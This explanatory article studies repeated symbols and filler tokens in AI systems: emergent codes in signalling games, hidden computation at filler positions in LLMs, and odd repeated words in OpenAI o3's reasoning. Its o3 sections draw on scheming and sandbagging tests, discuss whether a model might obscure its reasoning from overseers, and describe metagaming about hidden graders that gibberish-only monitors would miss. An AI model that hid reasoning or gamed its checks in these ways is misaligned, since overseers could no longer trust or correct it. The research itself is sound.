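### Why repeat when one symbol would do?

Without a penalty on length, a correct answer earns the same reward after two symbols as after thirty, so training doesn't push the speaker to drop unneeded symbols. Long messages can therefore persist, but this doesn't explain why they appear. Untrained speakers produced messages no longer than random typing would, so something in training must have lengthened them.

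The team traced the cause to the listener. They fed messages from several codes to 50 untrained listener networks and measured how far apart the networks' internal states were after different messages. The trained speakers' messages produced the widest separation. An untrained listener can tell such messages apart more easily, so a speaker that uses them is more likely to succeed early.

This test compared whole codes, so it did not isolate the effect of repetition. One result suggests that message length alone may explain much of how well the untrained listeners told messages apart. With 1,000 symbols, random typing produces messages about as long as the trained agents' but with almost no runs, and the listeners told these apart roughly as well as the agents' messages.

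Repetition may also have protected messages during training, when the program sampled each symbol from the speaker's probabilities. In that case the repeats would be redundancy, and their exact number would mean nothing. Chaabouni and colleagues did not test whether the listener used the run lengths.

### Testing whether the count matters

Two invented codes for four equally common objects show what such a test would involve:

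| Object | Count code | Letter code |
|---|---|---|
| Cup | AAB | AAB |
| Key | AAAB | AAAC |
| Hat | AAC | AAD |
| Pen | AAAC | AAAE |

In the count code, AAB and AAAB name different objects and differ only in the number of As. In the letter code, the number of As also varies with the object, but the last letter alone identifies the object. In both codes, the number of As carries one bit of information about the object, and a trained receiver could reach 100% success.

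An experimenter can tell the codes apart by altering messages before they reach the receiver. The table shows the expected success rates for a receiver that uses the count code, one that reads only the last letter of the letter code, and one that ignores all messages and always answers "cup". The first receiver is assumed to guess between the two remaining objects when it has no count to use.

| Change to the messages | Count code | Letter code | Messages ignored |
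|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Collapse every run to one copy | 50% | 100% | 25% |
| Turn two As into three, and three into two | 0% | 100% | 25% |
| Swap messages so that each object gets another's | 0% | 0% | 25% |

Swapping messages shows whether the receiver uses them, but not which part matters, because each message stays intact. Changing the count tests whether the receiver relies on it. If the sender saw the cup and the experimenter adds an A, a receiver that uses the count code should answer "key", while a confused receiver could give any answer.

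The result of collapsing the runs is harder to interpret, because the receiver never saw AB in training and may fail only because the message is unfamiliar. The experimenter can check this by training a new receiver on the collapsed messages. With the letter code, the new receiver could reach 100%. With the count code, it could not exceed 50%, because the collapsed messages for the cup and the key are identical. Retraining therefore shows whether the count is needed to identify the object. The experimenter can find out whether the original receiver uses the count by changing it in the messages sent to that receiver.

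### Messages that the receiver ignores

The As in the letter code depend on what the sender saw but do not affect what the receiver does. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes "positive signaling", where an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does, from "positive listening", where messages change the receiver's behaviour. Communication requires both, and the As show only positive signaling.

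The team found the first without the second in agents that played simple games. In each round, both agents saw new, random payoff tables and exchanged messages before each chose an action. An agent's message helped predict its own next action.

The team then trained agents while replacing every message with a random one before the other agent saw it. The original messages still predicted the sender's actions. In the smallest games, the mutual information between message and action was 0.198 with the replacement and 0.202 without it. The messages' usefulness therefore can't have produced the link.

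It came from the design of the networks, in which the same internal layers produced both the action and the message, so the two tended to vary together. When the team used separate networks, the figure dropped to 0.028. Even when messages did get through, changing one had almost no effect on the other agent's action in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest. Each agent could already predict the other's action from the payoff tables about as well as from the messages.

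A correlation between run length and input would therefore not be enough to show that the agents use a code. Cao and colleagues trained a classifier on their bargaining agents' messages, but it has the same limitation because it measured what the messages revealed about the sender, not how they affected the other agent.

Lowe and colleagues recommend substituting each possible message in turn, keeping everything else the receiver sees fixed, and measuring how the probabilities of its actions change. Averaging over many rounds can hide a real effect. If a message leads to one action under some payoff tables and to the opposite action under others, the message and the action can look unrelated overall even though the receiver relies on the message every time. Switching the channel off can make useless messages seem useful, since a network may fail simply because blank input is unfamiliar.

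The listener in Chaabouni and colleagues' game had no other source of information, so its high accuracy does show that it used the messages.

### Counts, positions and arbitrary meanings

When a run of repeated symbols carries meaning, the receiver may be reading which positions the symbol fills rather than how long the run is. In *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026) trained agents to describe pictures of two shapes in messages ten symbols long. In one of the resulting codes, every message began with 13 and 12 and had the symbol 10 in the same five consecutive positions, so those five 10s did not distinguish one picture from another. Only the other three positions varied, and a 10 in all three meant that both shapes were filled in but different.

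The full message for such a picture was 13, 12 and then eight 10s. The code may depend only on the symbols in three particular positions, but an analyst could easily conclude that a run of eight means "filled". Replacing one of the five constant 10s would help to test this, because breaking up the run should disrupt a receiver that counts but not one that reads only the three positions. Vanderplaetse and colleagues looked for patterns linking messages to pictures but did not alter messages in this way. The code also worked poorly, with 24% accuracy.

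The number of times a symbol repeats need not stand for a quantity either. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (Ben Zion, Carmeli et al., 2024) proves that when the receiver chooses from a set of candidates, agents can play optimally even if the inputs that share a message have nothing in common. A symbol repeated five times could stand for both a cup and a lorry, so an analyst who expects longer runs to mean "more" of something could miss a working code.

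Standard measures of structure could also miss this use of repetition. *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* (Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi, 2020) tested seven of them on hand-built codes. Most gave low scores when the meaning of a message was more than a simple combination of its symbols' separate meanings. None of the codes was based on counts, but one that used AAB and AAAB to mean different things would probably score low too, since no single A has a meaning of its own.

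### Language models in signalling games

Small networks trained from scratch can communicate using highly repetitive codes. This is little evidence that deployed language models use such codes, because those models start with a command of human language and developers do not normally train them with a partner to create a new one. Researchers have recently put language models into signalling games, but there is still no evidence that the models invent codes in which the number of repeats carries meaning, and most of the experiments were designed in ways that made them very unlikely to produce such evidence.

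In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had two copies of gpt-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, communicate about eight objects in messages with a fixed length of two or three symbols. The agents could learn only from a record of recent rounds and, in some versions, from notes or a shared table. In one version they had two symbols for three positions, so every message had to repeat a symbol. Most pairs ended up with a memorised list of messages for whole objects. Across runs, messages that carried more information about the target also carried more about the receiver's choice, with a correlation of 0.87. This is consistent with receivers using the messages, but the team did not alter messages to check, and they did not analyse repetition.

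A request for efficiency would discourage repetition further. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that models that process both images and text could develop language variants that may be more efficient than ordinary language, but they did so under explicit instructions.

The most detailed evidence comes from Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026), in *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*. The sender was GLM-5 and the receiver was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, two open models from different companies. A third model, Claude Opus 4.8, rewrote each agent's instructions based on its results, while both agents' weights stayed fixed. In the first game, each object was a string of four letters, and each message had twelve symbols from an alphabet of two.

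The two agents developed a code with three symbols for each letter, so "zjvx" became ggm mgm gmm mmm. On objects not seen in training, the receiver picked the right one out of eight candidates 91% of the time. The message for "zjvx" ends in five ms, two from v and three from x. The rule in the agents' plain-text instructions is about blocks of three symbols, not about counting repeats, but collapsing the runs would still ruin the message by reducing it to gmgmgm.

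Repeated blocks carried information in this game. An object that repeats a letter produces a message that repeats a block, so a reader who doesn't know the code can still rule out candidates with a different pattern. For example, the message for "kbb" could also fit "xqq", but not an object with three different letters. More than half of the possible four-letter objects repeat a letter. Anand and colleagues simulated a receiver that used only the pattern of repetition, without knowing what the blocks meant, and it was right 59% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The real pair succeeded 91% of the time, so it had learned more than the pattern.

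A second game left too few symbols for separate blocks. In the successful runs, the agents treated the three letters of each object as a number in base six and wrote it in binary, with p for 0 and w for 1. The object "xxj" has the value 2, so its message was ppppppwp, or 00000010. The six ps at the start are leading zeros that put the w in the position where it stands for 2. Repeated letters no longer produced repeated blocks, and the simulated receiver did barely better than chance, at 5.6% against 5%.

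Success in this game depended heavily on which model rewrote the instructions. Once the sender had a stable code, the receiver learned the full rule in one of ten runs with Opus 4.8 and in all four runs with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Messages in both games had a fixed length, so the agents could lengthen a run only by giving up symbols elsewhere. Anand and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef that allowed messages to grow, with one Llama model playing both roles. Many objects ended up sharing the same message. Agents in such a game could develop a code in which the number of repeats carries meaning, and changing that number in their messages would show whether the receiver had learned one.

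## Can repeated or empty tokens help the model that produces them?

In a signalling game, repetition helps only if a receiver uses it. A model can benefit from repeated tokens without a receiver, even if the tokens have no content, because it computes at every position in the text regardless of which token is there.

### How an empty token can do work

If a model has to answer immediately, it has one pass through its layers at the position just before the answer to finish the computation. Ten dots between the question and the answer add ten more positions, each with its own pass, and the last position can use their results.

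Suppose a user asks for the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and the model outputs a row of dots before answering. The model can recall 74 at one dot and 6 at another, then add them just before the answer. Its internal states at the dots differ from question to question, even though the dots are always the same.

Adding tokens quickly increases the number of comparisons a model makes. In a text of T tokens, each attention head compares every position with itself and all earlier ones, for a total of T(T + 1)/2 comparisons. A 20-token question requires 210, and the same question followed by 50 dots requires 2,485. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (Jang, Yang and Augenstein, 2025) treats the added positions as extra capacity, which a model may or may not be able to use.

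Filler has to come after the question, because the model's computation at each token can use only that token and earlier ones. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026), repeating the word "pause" after the question raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy at multiplying four-digit numbers by 8.9 percentage points, compared with only 1.6 points when the same words came before the question.

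A fixed row of dots also can't lengthen the chain of steps that leads to an answer. Results move only upwards through the layers, so the number of layers limits the longest chain, however many dots there are. A written chain of thought avoids this limit because the model writes down a result and then reads it again from the first layer. Greenblatt (2025) notes in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* that filler can still help with problems that need many sequential steps, even though it cannot remove the limit.

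### From trained to untrained use

Early chat models gained little or nothing from filler. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (Sachan, 2023) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 by having them write unrelated text such as "a b c d e" before answering, and found no benefit. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that small transformers could learn to use dots, so the transformer design itself does not explain the failure. They learned this only after training on suitable tasks whose steps could run in parallel. Around the same time, Goyal and colleagues trained models with a "pause" token. Models that had the token from the start of training improved on several benchmarks, while adding it only in later training gave mixed results.

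A more recent method lets the model choose among tokens that look meaningless, so unlike a fixed row of dots, they can carry information about the problem. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, added a reserved set of new tokens to a model's vocabulary. During part of the training, they hid the written reasoning from the model when it predicted the answer, so anything useful in that reasoning had to pass through the new tokens. The trained models used up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens and performed comparably.

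Greenblatt's experiments showed that many recent models can benefit from filler tokens without special training. Opus 4.5 had to answer 907 mostly easy contest problems immediately, and a count from 1 to 300 after each problem raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%. Greenblatt told the model in the prompt that the filler would give it extra space to process the problem, and this explanation alone might have helped. When Greenblatt kept the explanation but removed the filler, accuracy was 45.8%. With the filler but no explanation, it was 50.4%, so the gain came from the filler tokens.

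### What happens at the filler positions

Brauer and colleagues looked for this computation inside the network. Each of their prompts included five worked examples with filler and told the model to answer immediately. When the task was to recall two atomic numbers and add them, 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and counting to 50 raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. More of DeepSeek's answers changed than its small net gain suggests. With counting filler, 135 of 1,500 answers went from wrong to right, while others went from right to wrong.

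The team then used the logit lens, a method that applies the network's final step to the internal state at an earlier layer to show which token would score highest there. When DeepSeek answered correctly, the first atomic number was clearest at the first few filler positions and the second appeared later. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When DeepSeek answered wrongly, both atomic numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

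As with the Llama models that miscounted apples, a model does not necessarily use a value that can be read from it. To test whether it does, Brauer and colleagues copied the stored results at the filler positions from one question into another. They began with pairs of questions that add a recalled fact to a given number and differ only in the fact. With 100 dots, the copied results moved the first question's answer from about 96th to 11th among the model's candidates for the next token. The model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

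For sums of two atomic numbers, copying only the 12 positions where the first number was readable had 93% of the effect of copying all 53. Copying the other 41 had little effect. The answers therefore depended partly on what the model had computed at the dots. In most cases, copying did not swap the answer completely, perhaps because the last position still had direct access to the original question.

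For DeepSeek's sums, both atomic numbers were among the two strongest decoded numeric tokens in only 35% of cases. The rate rose to 82% when another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the 50 strongest tokens and guessed which values DeepSeek had been using. Sonnet relied on words in the list, such as the names of elements, to pick out the right numbers. Its success rate fell to 36% without the words and to 39% when random numbers replaced the true ones. The method also suits these tasks unusually well because each hidden step is a single number or name, which is easier to recognise than a plan or an intention would be.

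Filler can also raise accuracy when the model does no work on the question at the filler positions. Baherwani and colleagues had Qwen3-235B multiply four-digit numbers without worked examples, and counting filler raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. When they prevented the filler positions from attending to anything earlier in the prompt, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7%. The filler may have changed how later positions distributed their attention, or moved the answer to a more favourable position. The transplants are therefore important evidence, because a gain in accuracy is not enough to show hidden computation about a problem.

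In another experiment, filler improved performance on a second task that the output did not mention. The prompt told Opus 4.5 to reply "N/A" whenever the product of two numbers was odd. It did so in 33.5% of those cases without filler and 44.5% with it, while its accuracy on the other multiplications held up. This is a modest demonstration because the condition is easy to check. A product is odd only when both numbers are odd, which can be seen from their last digits. Filler did not significantly help with two harder conditions.

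### Why the gains vary so much

Baherwani and colleagues gave 13 models ten worked examples each and compared their accuracy with and without a count from 1 to 100 before the answer. The table shows the results for six of the models. The arithmetic problems have five to seven nested operations.

| Model | Arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% → 57% | 72% → 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51% → 62% | 96% → 97% |
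| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% → 33% | 71% → 78% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23% → 23% | 92% → 95% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11% → 10% | 70% → 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% → 99.9% | 98.5% → 100% |

Baseline ability explains part of the pattern. GPT-5.5 had almost no room to improve, and filler does little to help a model that can hardly solve the task without it. Qwen3.5-397B solved 0.9% of the arithmetic problems, and none of 17 kinds of filler changed that.

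Jang and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because their smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained the most. However, their main tests were multiple-choice, so even a weak model had a fair chance of guessing right. The largest gain, 12.4 points, was the best result from a search over six filler characters and many lengths, so it overstates what filler usually adds. With more than 1,024 filler tokens, accuracy almost always fell to the 20% range, about what guessing among four options would achieve.

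Whether these tokens help depends on the task as well as the model. DeepSeek V3 nearly doubled its accuracy on Brauer and colleagues' systems of equations, but on Greenblatt's nested arithmetic its accuracy rose only from 16.7% to 18.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The equations need about four steps from the given value to the answer, fewer than most of the arithmetic problems need. Perhaps only the shorter chains of steps fit within the model's layers, but neither study tested this.

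The effect of filler can depend on its type and on whether the prompt includes worked examples. When the researchers ran Qwen3.5-397B on their own hardware, it got 90.6% of multiplication problems right without filler. Fibonacci numbers raised its accuracy by 1.5 points, while lists of animals or fruits lowered it to zero. With the word lists, the model abandoned the short answer format and wrote very long outputs, so the zero score is weak evidence about its ability to compute at filler positions. Random numbers and digits of pi lowered Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication when the prompt had no worked examples, but raised it when the prompt had ten.

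### Repeating the question

Repeating the question also adds positions, but these hold content the model can use. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) attributes the advantage to the order in which models read. A token cannot attend to anything that comes after it, so repeating the prompt lets every token in the second copy attend to the whole prompt.

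One test gave a list of 50 names and then asked for the 25th, so the model first processed the names before reading which one it needed to find. Repeating the whole prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97%. Across seven models and a range of tests, repetition was significantly better in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly worse in none. The gains were larger when the answer options came before the question, as expected from the explanation.

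Leviathan and colleagues also padded the prompt with full stops to the same length as the repeated version, which brought no improvement. The gain therefore came from the second copy's content, not the extra positions. When they asked the models to reason step by step, repetition helped in 5 of 28 comparisons and hurt in one. The team's explanation is that reasoning often begins by restating the question anyway. If so, some of the restating in a chain of thought helps the model in the same way as repeating the prompt.

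Greenblatt compared repeats with counting filler on nested arithmetic:

| Model | Question once | Count to 100 | Question ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 59% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 32% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 26% | 33% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16% | 15% | 16% |

Opus 4.5 gained about equally from repeats and counting, so its gain may come mostly from the added positions. GPT-5.2 showed a clear gain only from repeats. Gemini 3 Pro improved with repeats and got much worse with counting, although a longer count raised its accuracy on contest problems from 46% to 53%. Repeats were generally more reliable than counting, but they do not help every model. In *mmPISA-bench* (2026), repeating the prompt helped a GPT model that was not using reasoning but did not help Claude Haiku.

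Adding more repetition or filler soon stops helping. On the same arithmetic problems, Opus 4.5's accuracy was 60% with both five and 40 copies of the question. With counting as filler, its accuracy peaked at 59% with a count to 100 and fell to 56% with a count to 1,000.

### Filler that the model writes itself

In most of these experiments, the researchers supplied the filler. The filler should help just as much if the model writes exactly the same text in the same place, because its internal states at those positions are the same. Consistent with this, Opus 4.5 gained 10.2 points on multiplication when it wrote "pause" repeatedly and 8.9 when the researchers inserted the words, a difference within the margin of error.

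The benefit is harder to measure when the model writes the filler itself, because it may not write what was requested. Brauer and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5 1,300 times to write filler and then an answer. It skipped the dots in 21% of attempts, wrote the wrong number of dots in 7% and reasoned in words in 1%. When it followed the format, its accuracy on the equations was 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with a count to 25, compared with 28.7% without filler.

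Discarding the responses in which a model writes out its reasoning can distort the result. When Baherwani and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 to count before answering arithmetic problems, it wrote out its reasoning in 61% of responses. The remaining answers were right 67% of the time, but a model may be more likely to skip the reasoning on easy problems. When the researchers supplied the word "Answer:" to stop it from reasoning, accuracy was about 58%. The same problem affects the study's most striking figure, a 30-point gain for Claude Opus 4.6, because the researchers could not supply text in that model's response.

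Training has not yet made filler that models write themselves much more useful. Baherwani and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-235B for correct answers and let it choose among types of filler. On multiplication, it soon settled on colours, fruits and NATO alphabet words, but its chance of getting at least one of eight attempts right was only about one percentage point higher than without filler. The models in these experiments wrote filler because the prompt asked for it or showed examples, so the results do not show that models start repeating themselves to gain extra computation.

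### Testing whether repeated tokens helped

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that a chain of thought cannot explain an answer without causal evidence. For repeated tokens, an experimenter can get such evidence by comparing three versions of a response: the original, one without the repeats, and one with neutral tokens of equal length in their place. The model then answers again from each version. If A is the accuracy:

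A(original) − A(deleted) = [A(original) − A(neutral)] + [A(neutral) − A(deleted)]

The first bracket measures the effect of the tokens' content, and the second measures the effect of having tokens there at all. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time with the original text, 65% with the repeats replaced by neutral tokens, and 50% with the repeats deleted. The repeats then add 20 percentage points, of which 15 do not depend on their content. An experimenter who tested only deletion might attribute all 20 to the wording.

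Deletion was misleading in this way in one of Baherwani and colleagues' experiments. Qwen3-235B received two problems in one prompt and wrote separate reasoning for each. Training rewarded a correct answer to the second problem and penalised the model if its first piece of reasoning discussed that problem. Afterwards, it got the second problem right 96.5% of the time. Deleting the first piece of reasoning lowered this to 94.4%, but replacing it with a single random token restored the full accuracy. Accuracy therefore depended on having something in that slot, but not on its content or length, so the drop after deletion was not evidence that the text contained hidden help. This makes a one-token version a useful addition to the comparison.

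If a response states a needed fact twice, deleting either copy may change nothing, while deleting both would ruin the answer. An experimenter studying a loop of 200 copies should therefore compare the results with all the copies, one copy, and none. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, avoid this problem by removing steps cumulatively and checking after each removal that the model still reaches the right answer. On mathematics problems that five models could rarely solve without reasoning, their best method kept 18% to 31% of the steps up to the point where the model could reach the answer. The wording of the other steps was unnecessary, but deletion alone does not show whether a model had also used their positions to compute.

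The replacement text has to be neutral for the model being tested. Animal names would have made almost any text look indispensable to Qwen3.5-397B, so experimenters should try several kinds of filler and check that the model still answers in the right format. Misleading text is not neutral either. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced a driving model's reasoning with incorrect reasoning, and its navigation score fell from 72% to 12%. The drop shows that the model followed the text, but not that it needed it. Versions trained to choose an action first and explain it afterwards did better. To measure how much the reasoning contributed, Lin and colleagues used padding of equal length instead.

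The same comparison would also work for stranger repetition, such as the repeated words in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Paraphrase tests instead check whether an effect depends on a text's exact form.

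## Do the repeated odd words in OpenAI o3's reasoning mean anything?

OpenAI's reasoning model o3, released in 2025, writes its chain of thought mostly in clipped but readable English. Now and then it writes words with no obvious connection to the task, such as "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". In that passage, o3 then repeated "overshadows", "illusion" and "disclaim" more than ten times.

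The passage comes from a 2025 study of scheming, which is when a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. But o3 uses these words in ordinary work too. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, a post on the forum LessWrong (1a3orn, 2025), reports that "marinade" is 8,344 times as frequent in o3's reasoning about science problems as in normal human text, and 6,943 times as frequent in its reasoning during alignment tests.

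### Six possible causes

1a3orn lists six possible causes of strange words during reinforcement learning and says several may act together. Three of these explanations lead to predictions about what would happen if someone removed the words.

| Possible cause | What the words do | If they are removed |
|---|---|---|
| New, better language | Express ideas more efficiently than English | Accuracy falls a great deal |
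| Spandrels | Nothing; they happened to accompany success | Accuracy falls slightly or not at all |
| Context refresh | Break up a repetitive line of thought | Accuracy falls somewhat |
| Deliberate obfuscation | Hide the reasoning from people | No prediction |
| Natural drift | Replace ordinary English without any gain | No prediction |
| Conflicting habits | Nothing; two learned procedures interfere | No prediction |

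The other three explanations lead to different predictions. If o3 were hiding its reasoning, the odd words should be more common where people are likely to check that reasoning, but "marinade" is slightly rarer in alignment tests than in science problems. If the language drifted naturally, penalising unusual language during training should not reduce accuracy. DeepSeek reported a slight loss of accuracy when it rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, so 1a3orn doubts that drift is the whole explanation. But that reward discouraged mixing languages, so the result may be weak evidence about odd uses of English words. If conflicting habits were the cause, strange text should appear mainly on unfamiliar kinds of question and should not increase much during training.

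On the context refresh account, the repeated nonsense pushes the old reasoning further into the past and makes room for a new approach. 1a3orn's example comes from a test of whether o3 would deliberately underperform. The model repeated "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, wrote that it was going insane, told itself to step back, and returned to the question. This return doesn't show that the repetition helped, because more text follows any loop that ends before the length limit. It would be better evidence if o3 tried new approaches more often after such passages than after equally long stretches of ordinary reasoning.

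### How training can reinforce a useless habit

A spandrel here means a habit that training reinforced because it happened to accompany success. 1a3orn compares it to an athlete's habit of always wearing red socks after winning several important games in them. The word comes from architecture, where a spandrel is the roughly triangular space beside an arch, which exists because the arch is curved. Biologists borrowed it for traits that arose as by-products of something else.

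Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds twice. Both successes and one of the six failures happen to contain a burst of "illusions". A simple form of reinforcement learning scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from its own. If a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the average is 0.25, so each success scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training applies an attempt's score to all of its tokens, so it reinforces the burst by a net 0.75 + 0.75 − 0.25 = +1.25, even though the burst didn't contribute to either success.

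Over many problems, a useless burst should be as likely to appear in a failed attempt as in a successful one, so training should encourage and discourage it about equally. It therefore needs some luck, or a bias in the training method, to become established as a spandrel.

Developers have seen something similar in other models. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes brief bursts of seemingly random tokens in a small reasoning model, such as a rare Chinese character in the middle of an argument about brackets. The text that followed mostly continued as if the stray token were absent. But some rewarded attempts contained such tokens, and the team found that this was likely to reinforce them. Meta reported a similar pattern in a coding model. Gibberish usually lowered the reward and became rarer early in training, but it could increase later when some successful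 attempts contained it.

Both reports support the mechanism, but neither shows that it produced o3's repeats. Washbourne and colleagues distinguish their stray tokens from repetition. Their tokens were extremely improbable, but random sampling occasionally picked them. In the most degraded version of the model, excluding such improbable tokens cut the share of flagged responses from 19.9% to 0.1%. Doing the same for o3 would probably have little effect on its repeated strings, because self-reinforcement makes repeated phrases probable.

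### Where Schoen and nostalgebraist disagree

Bronson Schoen, who co-wrote the 2025 scheming study, considers it almost certain that the exact repeats have no function, and certain that some other uses of the same words do. In one transcript, for example, o3 writes that a developer's instruction "overshadows" the user's, evidently meaning that it takes priority. The word choice is unusual, but the sentence makes sense and states a relevant fact.

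Schoen's view of the repeats has changed somewhat. In October 2025, a researcher who writes as Jozdien suggested that the strange words are not part of the argument but may still be slightly useful, perhaps because they give the model extra passes through its layers. Jozdien expected accuracy to fall slightly without them, and Schoen strongly agreed. Another commenter asked whether training had separated the repeated tokens from their meaning and led the model to use them for computation. The experiments with filler tokens show that this is possible in principle, but not that o3 gained anything from its own repeats.

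The blogger nostalgebraist agrees with Schoen that the exact repeats probably do nothing, but is more dismissive of the odd vocabulary as a whole. Nostalgebraist thinks OpenAI's models over-learn certain verbal habits and use them indiscriminately, in their answers as well as in their reasoning. For example, one later chat model often wrote headings saying it was about to put something gently. Models from other companies perform as well or better while reasoning in more ordinary English, so nostalgebraist attributes o3's style to a poorly constrained training process.

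Schoen objects that the other companies may have trained their models' reasoning to be readable. If so, their ordinary English doesn't show what happens when training rewards only the final answer. Schoen thinks the meanings of words tend to drift under that kind of training. nostalgebraist replies that this argument may be untestable, because strange reasoning would be taken as evidence of drift and readable reasoning would be attributed to undisclosed training. To resolve the dispute, a company would have to disclose how it trained a readable model, or train the same model twice, once with pressure to keep its reasoning readable and once without.

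DeepSeek's R1 had seemed to offer evidence from outside OpenAI. Jozdien had asked it 100 difficult science questions three times each and found many unreadable chains of thought. nostalgebraist (2026), in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, ran the same questions through a different hosting company:

| Result | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Responses scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
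| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |

Of the 60 least readable responses from the original host, 42 gave wrong answers. Much of the gibberish therefore seems to have come from a faulty installation of the model, and Jozdien largely accepted this. Jozdien also pointed out that unreadable reasoning could help a model more than no reasoning, even if readable reasoning would help most. nostalgebraist agreed that the new results do not rule this out. Similarly, the success of models that reason in plain English shows that the odd words are unnecessary, but o3 may still use them.

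### Did safety training increase the repeats?

Schoen has also argued that the extreme repeats come almost entirely from safety training. OpenAI first trained o3 by reinforcement learning to improve its capabilities, then fine-tuned it, as part of safety training, on examples that included a chain of thought. Schoen compared reasoning from before and after this fine-tuning and reports that the earlier text already used words in unusual ways but lacked the long repeated strings. Schoen found this surprising, and nostalgebraist accepts that reinforcement learning did not cause the looping.

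If that is right, the lucky-socks story does not explain the exact repeats, at least not through the rewards for capability. Fine-tuning may have disturbed a style of reasoning the model had already learned, and self-reinforcement could then have sustained the loops. However, Schoen's claim rests on reading transcripts, not on published rates of repetition at each stage of training. OpenAI could check it by running the same problems on versions of o3 saved before and after safety training and counting the repeated strings.

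### Words that changed their meaning

Some of o3's vocabulary looks much less strange, and an observer can probably learn more from it. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied versions of o3 saved during its capabilities training, before any safety training. They define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. For example, a model asked to fix a program is metagaming if it considers whether a hidden grader will inspect its method.

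The words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare early in this training. Later versions used them more often, and a growing share of those uses referred to something outside the scenario, such as whoever or whatever was judging the model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya traced this across five kinds of test, including one where the model could falsify a log and another where it played a repeated game.

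"Disclaim" and "illusions" stand out in a simple comparison of word frequencies with ordinary web text, but finding the new uses of "scoreboard" took extensive manual review. A frequency count can show that a word is common, but not what it refers to. A monitor that searched only for gibberish would miss these words, even though they can reveal that the model is reasoning about who is checking its work.

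Another example is "Redwood", which OpenAI found in the reasoning more often than the name "OpenAI". Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, but the model used the word loosely for things related to deception, evaluation or alignment. This meaning is broad, but it varies with the subject in a way a reader can learn.

1a3orn suggests that o3's use of "watchers" may be an early step towards a new language, while some commenters think it is a natural word for people who might read one's thoughts. New jargon is still far from a new language, as 1a3orn later argued. Either way, the evidence that words like this mean something is much better than the evidence for the repeated strings, because the researchers compared how o3 used the words across situations and stages of training.

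### What users' experiments can show

One user inserted "disclaim", "marinade" and "illusions" into a request for a sudoku puzzle, and o3 carried out the request without mentioning them. When the user inserted "glitch", "quantum" and "syntax" instead, o3 remarked on the odd wording. The user suggested that o3 treats the words it often repeats as padding.

A second user repeated the "glitch" prompt, and o3 commented only that it was aiming for a more "glitchy" feel. When given near-synonyms of its own words, such as "renounce" for "disclaim", o3 made one brief, inaccurate comment. These were single trials, and the users saw only a summary of the reasoning, which may have omitted a remark. "Glitch" also suggests a puzzle theme more readily than "disclaim" does. More importantly, o3 may handle a word in a user's request differently from the same word in its own reasoning.

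In published transcripts from one set of tests, "marinade" appeared 114 times, 100 of them in the exact phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". That looks more like a stock phrase than a word chosen for its meaning. One user found that such sequences recur and grow within a chain of thought but differ between chains. Self-reinforcement would produce this pattern, but a code invented for each problem could look similar, so the pattern alone doesn't rule out a message.

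Commenters have also discussed blocks of dots in GPT-5's reasoning, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published in 2025. One commenter, StanislavKrym, observed that nearly every block contained exactly 16 dots, but noted that METR had removed some dots and spaces for brevity, so the published blocks may not be their original lengths. METR's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* (2025) compares a later model's reasoning with GPT-5's but does not discuss dots, so it cannot confirm the count.

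Even if the count is right, a length that never changes carries no information. Tokenizers often encode a long run of punctuation as one token, so the model might produce a block of 16 dots in a single step. The block would then add only one position for computation, not 16.

### An experiment that could settle the question

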